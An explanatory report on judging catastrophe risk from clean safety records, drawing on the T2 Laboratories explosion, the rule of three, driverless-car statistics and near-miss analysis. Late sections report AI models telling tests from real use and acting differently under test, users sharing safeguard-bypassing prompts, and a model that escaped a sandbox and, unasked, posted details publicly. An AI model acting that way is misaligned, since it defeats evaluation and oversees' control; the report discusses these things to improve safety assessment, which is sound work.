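# Learning safe behaviour when the training data contain no catastrophes

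## How can a long run of safe operation hide a catastrophe?

Machine learning systems learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A catastrophe, in this report, is an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once, so nobody can learn to avoid it by trial and error. A record of safe operation contains no catastrophes, so a system that learns from it has no direct evidence of where disaster begins. Researchers study how such a system can still learn to avoid catastrophes, and how people can judge beforehand whether it will. The chemical industry has a similar problem, and one accident there shows how it arises.

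### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

On 19 December 2007, a reactor burst at T2 Laboratories, a twelve-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four employees, including one of the company's two owners, and injured another 32 people, 28 of them at neighbouring businesses. The fullest account is *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents.

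T2 made a petrol additive in batches. In the first step, the operator heated an organic compound, a solvent called diglyme and blocks of sodium metal. The sodium melted and reacted with the organic compound, giving off heat, so the operator turned the heating off at about 300°F and started the cooling at about 360°F. One of the owners, a chemist, had worked out the recipe in 2000 and 2001 by running about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor to establish the chemistry and find the best yield. He reported no extreme heating and no temperature above 380°F (193°C). The small reactor needed a little heat occasionally and no cooling.

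Above 390°F (199°C) a different reaction starts, between the sodium and the solvent. The Board discovered this afterwards, when it commissioned twelve laboratory tests of the recipe and its ingredients. In sealed test cells the second reaction raised the temperature by up to 2,340°F a minute and burst the cells. So 110 batches had stopped ten degrees short of the temperature at which it starts. Normal production ran at about 350°F, which left a 40°F margin that the owners probably did not know they were relying on.

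The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, roughly nine thousand times the volume of the laboratory one, and problems appeared early. Batch 1, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly, and T2 added cooling to the first step. Batch 5 became a runaway reaction, one that makes heat faster than the cooling can remove it and so speeds itself up. Batch 10 also grew hotter than expected, though less severely. These were near misses, events that went part of the way to a catastrophe before a safeguard or luck stopped them. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches and never repeated a batch to isolate the cause. After batch 11 the other owner, a chemical engineer, wrote to the investors announcing a successful start. At batch 42 the company made the batches a third larger, with no further chemical analysis on record. By the end of 2007 it was making three batches a week.

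The reactor burst on batch 175, ten minutes after the operator had someone call the owners. The Board considered insufficient cooling the only credible cause, but could not establish which part had gone wrong.

The 174 batches failed to reveal this mostly because batches that stayed near 350°F gave evidence only about operation near that temperature. A thousand more would have added nothing about 400°F. A run without failures puts a statistical ceiling on the failure rate, but only for conditions like those of the run. There had been some warnings, though. Robert Hall, who supervised the investigation, said in a U.S. Chemical Safety Board press release, *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009), that T2 had missed the underlying hazard despite several near misses. The company treated each near miss as a fault in the recipe, and the good batches that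 followed seemed to confirm the repair.

A safeguard designed from normal operation can fail to protect against dangers that don't appear in normal operation. According to employees, the engineer had sized the reactor's rupture disk, a plate that breaks to let pressure out, for the hydrogen that a normal batch gives off. The disk was set to break at 400 pounds per square inch. The Board calculated that a relief device of any size with that setting would probably have been useless once the second reaction had begun. A setting of 75 would probably have vented the reactor during the first reaction and kept the second from starting.

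### What training leaves open

Developers of machine-learning systems are in a similar position. Their systems learn from examples, called training data. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit these examples well. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that scored well. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and the conditions in which people later use the system. For example, a reactor undergoes distribution shift if its operators know how it behaves at 350°F and it then reaches 400°F.

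A model's good fit to the data is little evidence of how it will perform in the unseen region, meaning the conditions, inputs or actions that do not occur in the training or test data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines training as minimising the average error on examples from the familiar domain, so errors elsewhere are not counted. Many different models can fit the same examples equally well but give different results outside them, a problem called underspecification.

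*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example using a textbook model of an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate βIS/N − I/D, where S is the number of people still susceptible, N is the population, β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the rate is approximately (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially, at a speed that depends only on the difference β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not the separate values of β and D.

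As an illustration, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 1.2 and D = 1. In this model the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which is about 30% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second. Nobody could tell the two apart from the first weeks of data. D'Amour and colleagues found that parameters that fitted the early data identically gave peaks orders of magnitude apart, and that the answer their program returned depended on the arbitrary value from which it started searching. They had generated the data from the model itself, so the form of the model was exactly right and the problem came entirely from what the data did not cover.

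This happens with real data too. The same researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic records, all about equally accurate for a British population. Their accuracy varied far more on people outside that group, and their ranking on the British test set barely carried over (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement). Picking the predictor that did best on the British test set was therefore close to picking one at random for everyone else.

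A model may still behave well in the unseen region, but the data do not determine whether it will. That depends on the design of the model, the starting point, or knowledge that people bring in from outside. Epidemiologists use outside knowledge when they draw on separate evidence about how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet. An engineer at T2 could have done something comparable with a heat balance, which compares the heat a reaction makes with the heat the equipment can remove.

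A model can also fail without any sign of error when its inputs differ from its training data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of accident risks in machine learning, mentions speech recognisers trained on clean recordings. They perform very poorly on noisy recordings, yet often assign high confidence to their wrong answers. A safety check that depends on a trained model can fail in the same way.

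A reinforcement learning system gathers its own data, but it must not learn about catastrophes by causing them. Common methods of exploration pick some actions at random, or treat untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. In a video game, a bad action loses a life. Amodei and colleagues point to robot helicopters and industrial control systems, where the harm could be much greater, and observe that a person curious about tigers does better to buy a book on them than to buy a tiger. Information about a catastrophe likewise has to come from a source other than the system's own experience, and whether such a source exists depends on the catastrophe.

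### Known, foreseeable, unconceived

Some catastrophes are well known even though they are absent from the data. A robot helicopter that has never crashed has no crashes in its log, but its designers know that it could hit the ground. They can turn that knowledge into a hand-written rule that overrides the learned policy and makes the helicopter climb whenever it flies too low. As Amodei and colleagues say, this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

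T2's catastrophe, by contrast, was foreseeable, but nobody had looked for it. A 1960 patent that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists as related to the process suggests that sodium and diglyme react just above T2's working temperature. One of T2's design consultants had said that the company needed a hazard and operability study, a systematic review of what happens when each part of a process departs from its intended state. The Board found no evidence that T2 ever carried one out. The most telling fact is that investigators looking for a danger found it in twelve tests, while a man looking for yield had run 110 batches without finding it. The investigators had the advantage of knowing that something had exploded, but anyone could have used their method in 2001.

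MFG Chemical, a company in Georgia whose reactor released a toxic cloud in 2004, had made much the same mistake. It designed its bench tests to raise yield and cut costs, and it searched the literature for patent restrictions when it should have searched for hazards. People trying to make a product collect data under conditions where the product comes out well, and a learning algorithm pursuing reward is likely to do the same.

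This seems to be the usual pattern in the chemical industry. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) covers 167 serious incidents in the United States between 1980 and 2001. Over 90% of them involved hazards already documented in publicly available literature. Among the incidents with some information on causes, more than 60% involved poor practice in identifying or evaluating hazards. However, causes and lessons were on record for only a fifth of the incidents, and a hazard is much easier to find in the literature after an explosion has shown what to look for. Still, the figures suggest that previously unknown hazards cause only a small share of incidents, at least in a field with a century of chemistry behind it.

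The remaining case is a catastrophe nobody has conceived of. Nobody can give a current example, and past examples are hard to distinguish from dangers people could have found if they had looked. Such catastrophes are probably a larger share of the total in newer fields, which have less written guidance. Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as systems became more autonomous. An agent running a power grid, for example, might fail in more ways than anyone could list. Limits written for particular dangers don't protect against unforeseen ones. Only more general measures can, such as staying close to familiar conditions or stopping when they change.

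### Staying out, and judging whether a system will

The learner has to stay out of the catastrophic region, and the evaluator has to decide whether it will. An evaluator here is anyone who judges from tests, records or analysis whether a system is safe enough to use.

A learner can succeed where an evaluator fails. A T2 plant with dependable cooling might have kept its mixture below 390°F for decades without anyone knowing about the second reaction. The plant would have been safe, but nobody could have shown why. Even an evaluator who knows the exact boundary may be unable to say whether a particular controller will cross it when a valve sticks. The learner can also make up for what it doesn't know by running cooler or calling for help early, though this reduces output somewhat. Such caution is less useful to an evaluator, because rejecting every system with an unseen region would mean rejecting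 nearly all of them.

Evaluators also depend on what the operator has found out. T2's investors had the letter that followed batch 11. The city's fire department had inspected the site, and it held drills for sodium emergencies because T2 had reported sodium among its chemicals. Neither the investors nor the fire department had evidence about how the mixture behaved at 400°F, and T2 had none to give them.

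### Why the problem arises for frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first train a frontier model on a very large amount of material from across the internet, then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Increasingly, developers also connect the model to tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text.

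The worst outcomes that people fear from such models include a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help, and AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Nobody can or should collect examples of these outcomes, so evidence on the risks of future capabilities comes, as Bengio and colleagues say, from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Evaluators still have to reach verdicts. In 2025 several developers declined to treat the absence of a catastrophe as proof of safety. They released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons.

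The comparison with a reactor is only partly apt. A frontier model is better placed than T2 was in that its training material can include written accounts of danger, such as accident reports, histories, warnings and a good deal of fiction. But that material contains no record of a system like itself taking the step that led to disaster, and knowing about a danger from text does not guarantee that the model will avoid it in action.

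In other respects the model is harder to assess. T2's unseen region lay along a single scale, temperature, and a thermometer would have shown the operators how near they were. No such scale exists for the requests, tools and circumstances that a general-purpose model may meet, so it is often unclear how close a new situation is to the tested ones. A model may also act differently when it detects a test, whereas sodium and diglyme react above 390°F whether or not anyone is watching. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently under test, even a very long record of safe tests describes only its behaviour under test, and ordinary use becomes part of the unseen region.

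## What does a record with no catastrophes prove?

One line of algebra gives the upper bound that a clean record places on the failure rate, and this bound is usually much higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system faces n independent trials, such as batches, surgical operations or miles of driving, each with the same chance p of failure. The chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be unlikely. By convention, statisticians find the p at which a clean run would have a 5% chance by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

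If no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for n above 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out a death rate above about 3% with 95% confidence.

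The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a record with no catastrophes would occur less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, which would depend on how likely different rates were beforehand. Nor is 3/n a best guess, since the true rate may be far lower or even zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later predictions and decisions.

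T2 made 174 batches without an explosion, and solving the equation exactly gives a ceiling of 1.7% per batch. The 133 batches made after the company raised the batch size are more relevant, because a larger batch makes more heat for the same reactor to remove. They give a ceiling of 2.2%. At three batches a week, even a 1.7% risk would mean one explosion about every four and a half months on average.

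The explosion on batch 175 was consistent with this record. With a constant risk of 0.5% per batch, a company would have a 42% chance of making 174 batches without an explosion. At T2's final pace, it could still expect an explosion about every fifteen months. A plant would have to run for 3,000 years without exploding to show from its record alone that it would explode less than once in 1,000 years.

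The same arithmetic applies to a language model, which people use far more often than T2 ran its reactor. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 test prompts and sees no dangerous answer. The ceiling on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times, a failure rate at that ceiling would produce 300,000 dangerous answers. Lowering the ceiling to one in a billion would take three billion test prompts without a dangerous answer, and those prompts would have to be a fair sample of what users will send.

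### Failure rates too low to test

Computer scientists met this problem when computers took over tasks such as flying aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from the best-known requirement in civil aviation: fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure.

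*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to directly test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing n copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by n, so 10,000 copies would need 114 years. That single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

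Developers usually fix each fault as it appears during testing, and a statistician can try to extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did so with data from an experimental program that failed on 98% of its inputs after one bug had been removed and on 0.08% after six had. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target once its developers had removed 23 bugs. Finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

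Butler and Finelli found that testing could be practical for a system that rarely receives inputs. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a tiny chance of error per input adds up quickly. If a system received only one input a month and testers could run each test in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to reach the expected first failure. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because real-time control systems receive inputs much more often. But some safeguards are rarely called on, such as an emergency shutdown that acts only when something else has gone wrong. For those, the difficulty is making each test resemble a real emergency.

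Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate, called a prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. They showed that for an observer with no initial view, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving a thousand more, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving a million more.

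An observer who does have an initial view can end up more confident, but mostly because of that view. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the person must already have put that chance at about 46%.

Trusting the developers' methods isn't enough to show that a system is safe either. If an observer starts with no opinion of a method, and the method then produces an adequate system n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty successes out of twenty, there is still a 4.5% chance that the next system falls short, and few methods have a record that long or that well documented.

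Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. Some readers had taken the 1993 paper to set a fixed numerical limit. Cheap computing had also made very long simulated tests possible, and doubts about the test itself matter more in such cases. The simulator may be unrealistic, or the program that marks the results may overlook some kinds of failure. If an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the marking program cannot detect the failure that matters, a billion clean runs do not reduce that chance.

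### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-known modern case. American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence, which is 3 divided by the human death rate. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than twelve years to drive that far. At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million miles. Showing a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about five billion miles, because the evaluator must tell two similar rates apart.

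Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale. Bayesian statisticians have studied what other evidence an evaluator could use. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) considered an evaluator who is 90% confident before testing that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Such confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers have verified separately. The evaluator has no opinion about how the remaining 10% is spread over worse failure rates, so the method assumes the spread that gives the least favourable answer.

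The evaluator starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and needs odds of 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. In the least favourable case, a bad car is only just worse than a human driver, with a death rate p of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driving n miles without a death then multiplies the odds by about e^(pn). The odds need to grow by a factor of 19/9, or 2.11, so pn must reach ln 2.11, which is 0.75. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the original figure.

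An evaluator with only 10% initial confidence starts at odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. So prior evidence can cut the testing considerably, but only if the evidence is good, and a sceptic may need more miles than the rule of three suggests. In both cases, the method does not support any claim stronger than the one the evaluator already partly believed.

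Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven roughly the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Injury crashes are common enough for this to be strong evidence. The same mileage is weaker evidence about deaths, since human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance.

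An evaluator also has to decide which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person died. Counting one death raises the ceiling from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Despite this excellent average, Waymo's cars turned out to handle some situations badly. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The department had restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company had taken corrective steps, but its cars kept entering closures.

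The department called the pattern an imminent hazard to public safety. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too. The company says there were no injuries or collisions. The 82% figure and the order can both be right, because a car may drive better than people almost everywhere and still handle one uncommon situation badly.

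### What breaks the bound

The rule of three assumes that the trials are alike and independent, and that they cover future conditions. Strigini explicitly stated the first assumption, that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, when he defended Kalra and Paddock's reasoning in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

In practice, the software and the places where it drives change all the time. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a change requires. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver, and the company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the evaluator is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the evaluator is 99% certain, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles. At 80%, it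 needs about 170 million more, which is more than it needed in the first city. The same figures apply to a new version of the software.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and that people can gain confidence in the repaired system only by running it for a long time without failure. T2's first ten batches, each with a changed recipe, are therefore weak evidence about the final recipe. Similarly, tests run before a model is retrained are weak evidence about the retrained model.

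Trials can also depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how failures cluster. A program may fail on a whole group of similar inputs, and because conditions usually change gradually, a system that encounters one of these inputs tends to encounter more of them and fail repeatedly. For instance, a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row. A system that doesn't encounter such inputs builds up a long run without failures, but that run provides very little independent evidence.

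Salako and Zhao built doubt about whether the trials are independent into the Bayesian calculation. They found that in some cases a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few scattered failures, because scattered failures suggest that the trials were independent. They also found that an evaluator who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing. Beyond some point, further clean results make such an evaluator less confident that the system is good enough.

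If an evaluator tests a language model on 10,000 prompts made by rewording 50 basic requests, the prompts may not be independent trials. When the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the test amounts to about 50 trials. If it finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 6%, not 0.03%. Failures in use may also cluster, because a user who finds a prompt that gets around a safeguard can publish it for thousands of others to copy.

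A record proves least about situations it rarely covers. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through or beside a freeway closure. Then 270 million miles include only 27,000 such miles, and a flawless record on them would leave a ceiling of one failure in 9,000 miles. Averaging over all roads hides this. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates reliability separately for each driving situation, which shows where evidence is thin, but only for situations that somebody has thought to list. T2's batches included none at 400°F, so n was zero for that temperature and the rule gives no ceiling.

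Even in a well-covered region, a log can mislead evaluators if it omits what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that checks a driverless car's plans and decides whether to intervene. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between them. Salako and Muhammad proved that evaluators who try to be cautious with such a log can still be dangerously optimistic.

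### What near misses add

A clean record is weak evidence partly because a day on which nothing went wrong counts the same as a day on which two safeguards failed and the third held. Recording near misses recovers some of this information. They happen much more often than catastrophes, so an analyst can estimate their rate directly. To estimate the rate of catastrophes, the analyst then multiplies the near-miss rate by the chance that all the remaining safeguards would have failed.

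Suppose a plant loses its reactor cooling 12 times in three years, and each time a backup water supply takes over. The plant has had no explosion in that time, so the rule of three gives a ceiling of one explosion a year, which is too high to be useful. But suppose tests also show that the backup fails on one demand in 50 and the pressure relief on one in 100. With four cooling losses a year, the estimated rate is 4 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0008 explosions a year, or one in 1,250 years. The plant would have to run for 3,750 years without an explosion to support that figure from its record alone.

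This calculation replaces one impossible experiment with several manageable ones. Twelve events put the yearly rate of cooling failures between about two and seven. By the rule of three, 150 tests of the backup and 300 of the relief device, all without a failure, would support the figures used for them.

The weak point is the multiplication, because the last factor has to be the chance that the relief device fails when the cooling and the backup have already failed. If the backup failed because of poor maintenance, the relief device has probably been poorly maintained too. If its chance of failure in those circumstances is one in ten rather than one in 100, the estimate becomes one explosion in 125 years. The method also covers only accidents that begin with a loss of cooling.

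At T2 the remaining factors were close to one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company ran its cooling parts until they broke and that the reactor's cooling drain valve had failed during operation at least once since 2006. The site had a second source of water, but the operator could not bring it in quickly, and the rupture disk was set to burst at too high a pressure to help, so almost any serious loss of cooling during the first reaction would have led to an explosion. An analyst who knew the mixture could run away could have worked that out from the maintenance log and a drawing of the plant.

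The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made this kind of analysis routine. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979 and reviews faults and mishaps at American nuclear power plants. Analysts take a computer model of the plant's safeguards, mark the ones that failed during the event, and calculate the chance that the rest would also have failed, leading to reactor core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

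In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The Commission's analysts estimated the added chance of core damage at about six in a thousand. The plant had never had a core accident, so counting accidents would have made it look perfectly safe.

An earlier event at the same plant shows what such a programme is for, because it included most of the steps that later led to a meltdown elsewhere. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and someone closed off the leak after about twenty minutes. Eighteen months later the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor had been running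 at nearly full power. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

The precursor figures are only as accurate as the plant model used to calculate them. If the model omits a route to disaster, the calculation gives that route a probability of zero. Nuclear engineers have spent decades on these models, and few other industries have any as detailed.

### Which small events predict large ones

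Before the fatal explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, there were warning signs in start-ups that everyone regarded as successful. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a distillation tower overfilled it with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a drum that vented into the open air, forming a vapour cloud that ignited and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Federal investigators found that the liquid had risen too high in most of the tower's earlier start-ups, and that the same drum had released flammable material in eight serious incidents over the preceding years. The company had not properly investigated this pattern.

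Each of those start-ups added one to the count of start-ups without an accident. In a precursor analysis, each would have counted as an event in which the first safeguard, the limit on the liquid level, had already failed. The tower's level gauge made this harder to notice because it covered only the bottom few feet. The dangerous levels were above that range, where nobody could tell from the reading how high the liquid was.

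BP closely tracked one kind of small accident, injuries to individual workers, and its injury rate had been improving. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that the company had mistaken the improvement for a sign that its processes were safe. The idea behind that mistake goes back to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated from accident files that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

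Critics reply that slips and cut fingers have different causes from explosions, so a refinery can reduce minor injuries without reducing its risk of an explosion. The Texas City explosion is evidence for this, but the overfilled towers there were also small events, and they predicted the explosion rather well. A small event is a useful predictor when it removes one of the safeguards between normal operation and a particular catastrophe, as a high liquid level does and a worker's twisted ankle usually doesn't.

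Hindsight also makes near misses hard to interpret. After an explosion, investigators search for earlier warnings and nearly always find some. Nobody searches the plants that didn't explode, which may have had just as many. To judge how worrying a near miss is, an analyst needs to know how often it occurs without an accident afterwards. Reporting habits distort the count as well, since a rise in reported near misses may only mean that staff have become more honest. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the remaining safeguards avoids some of these problems, because an analyst can do it before any explosion and in the same way for every plant.

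### Near misses with AI models

AI developers have begun to publish near misses of their own. They usually test a powerful model inside a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the internet and the company's other systems. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview that an early version of the model had escaped from a sandbox. Researchers had told it to try to escape and, if it succeeded, to send a message to the person running the test. The model did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of what it had done on several obscure but public websites.

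As in the cooling example, there are two factors, and this event is mainly evidence about the second. It shows that the sandbox could fail when a capable model tried to leave, much as testing a backup pump shows whether it starts on demand. It is much weaker evidence about the first factor, how often a model would try to leave without being told to. The model's unrequested posts outside the sandbox are some evidence about that, but a rate cannot be estimated from a single episode.

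The later factors are even harder to estimate. After a model leaves its sandbox, the remaining safeguards are things like staff who notice, monitoring software, and the model's own unwillingness to do harm. A plant engineer can test a relief valve 300 times, but nobody has a comparable series of trials for these safeguards. They may well fail together, since a model able to get past one is more likely to get past the next. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an estimate from one model may be out of date before anyone has collected enough near misses to make it precise.

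## How can engineers calculate a danger that no one has met?

Chemical engineers can find the conditions under which an explosion would begin without waiting for an explosion or even a near miss. They can list the ways a process might leave its normal conditions, then use physics and small tests to calculate what would happen next. A limit found this way is a first-principles constraint, meaning that it comes from known laws or a system's design rather than a record of past outcomes. A company can therefore know the limit before it makes its first batch.

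### Asking what could go wrong

Engineers usually draw up the list with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) traces the method to 1963, when three people at the British company ICI met regularly for several months to go through the design of a new phenol plant. Pilkington describes the steps in *How to Assess Hazards*. A team divides the plant into sections and states what each section should do. It then combines guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For each resulting deviation, such as "no flow" or "more pressure", the team asks what could cause it, what it would lead to and whether the existing safeguards are enough.

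Some guide words take more imagination to apply. "As well as" means that everything intended happens and something else happens too, and "other than" means that something quite different happens. For cooling water, "as well as" might lead a team to think of dissolved minerals that slowly coat the inside of the pipes. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that teams will probably miss important deviations if they pick them by rote from a standard set.

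Here is how one line of a study of T2's reactor might have looked. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed these causes after the explosion.

| Part of the study | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended state | Water enters the cooling jacket once the mixture reaches about 360°F |
| Deviation | No flow |
| Possible causes | The supply valve sticks shut; the drain valve sticks open; the compressed air that moves the valves fails; mineral scale blocks the pipe; a faulty sensor reads too low, so the control system never calls for water |
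| Consequences | The reaction heats the mixture, which speeds up the reaction; the pressure rises; final temperature unknown |
| Existing safeguards | A manual bypass valve; a second source of water that the operator cannot bring in quickly; a rupture disk set at 400 pounds per square inch |
| Actions | Find out how hot the mixture can get; check the rupture disk against the answer; install backup cooling that starts at once; write instructions for a loss of cooling |

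The cooling system had no duplicate parts, so a single fault could stop the water. T2's procedures had once told operators what to do if that happened, but the version in use in December 2007 did not. A team working through this line would probably have noticed both problems. It would also have found that nobody could fill in the final temperature. The Board concluded that a thorough HAZOP would probably have shown T2 that it needed to test the reaction. A study can thus lead people to a danger that none of them knows about, as long as they investigate what they cannot fill in.

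### How many hazards do the studies miss?

A team can also overlook the relevant hazard. Morton International, which made dyes in New Jersey, analysed the hazards of one of its processes in 1990 and again in 1995. Neither analysis considered a runaway reaction, although the Board calls this one of the most common reactive hazards. In April 1998 the reaction ran away in a 2,000-gallon vessel, set off a second reaction and caused an explosion that injured nine people.

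One way to measure how often teams miss hazards is to compare their methods with real incidents. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged that the four methods, which included HAZOP, would have identified 55% of the contributing factors overall, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and only 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

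Hospitals use a related method, in which staff list how each step of a treatment could fail. According to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff using this method at a British radiotherapy centre had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. This figure may overstate how many failures staff miss, because they prevent many of those they anticipate, so the incidents that still happen will include a disproportionate number that they missed.

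Engineers can also estimate how many hazards remain unfound by having two teams analyse the same system and comparing their lists. Biologists count animals in a similar way. They tag some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. If two teams find N₁ and N₂ hazards, and N₁₂ of these are on both lists, the estimated total is N₁N₂/N₁₂. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied this to two companies competing for a British defence contract. One listed 40 hazards and the other 41, with 35 in common, which gives a total of about 47, so each company had found roughly 86%. Together they had found 46, which implies that both companies had missed only about one hazard.

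That last figure is too optimistic to trust, because the formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice both teams find the obvious hazards and both may miss an obscure one, which then doesn't appear in the comparison. Teams also share gaps in their training. In a 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments, cited by the Board, only 11% required process safety in the core degree. Two teams without that training could agree on every hazard they list and still overlook the same dangerous reaction.

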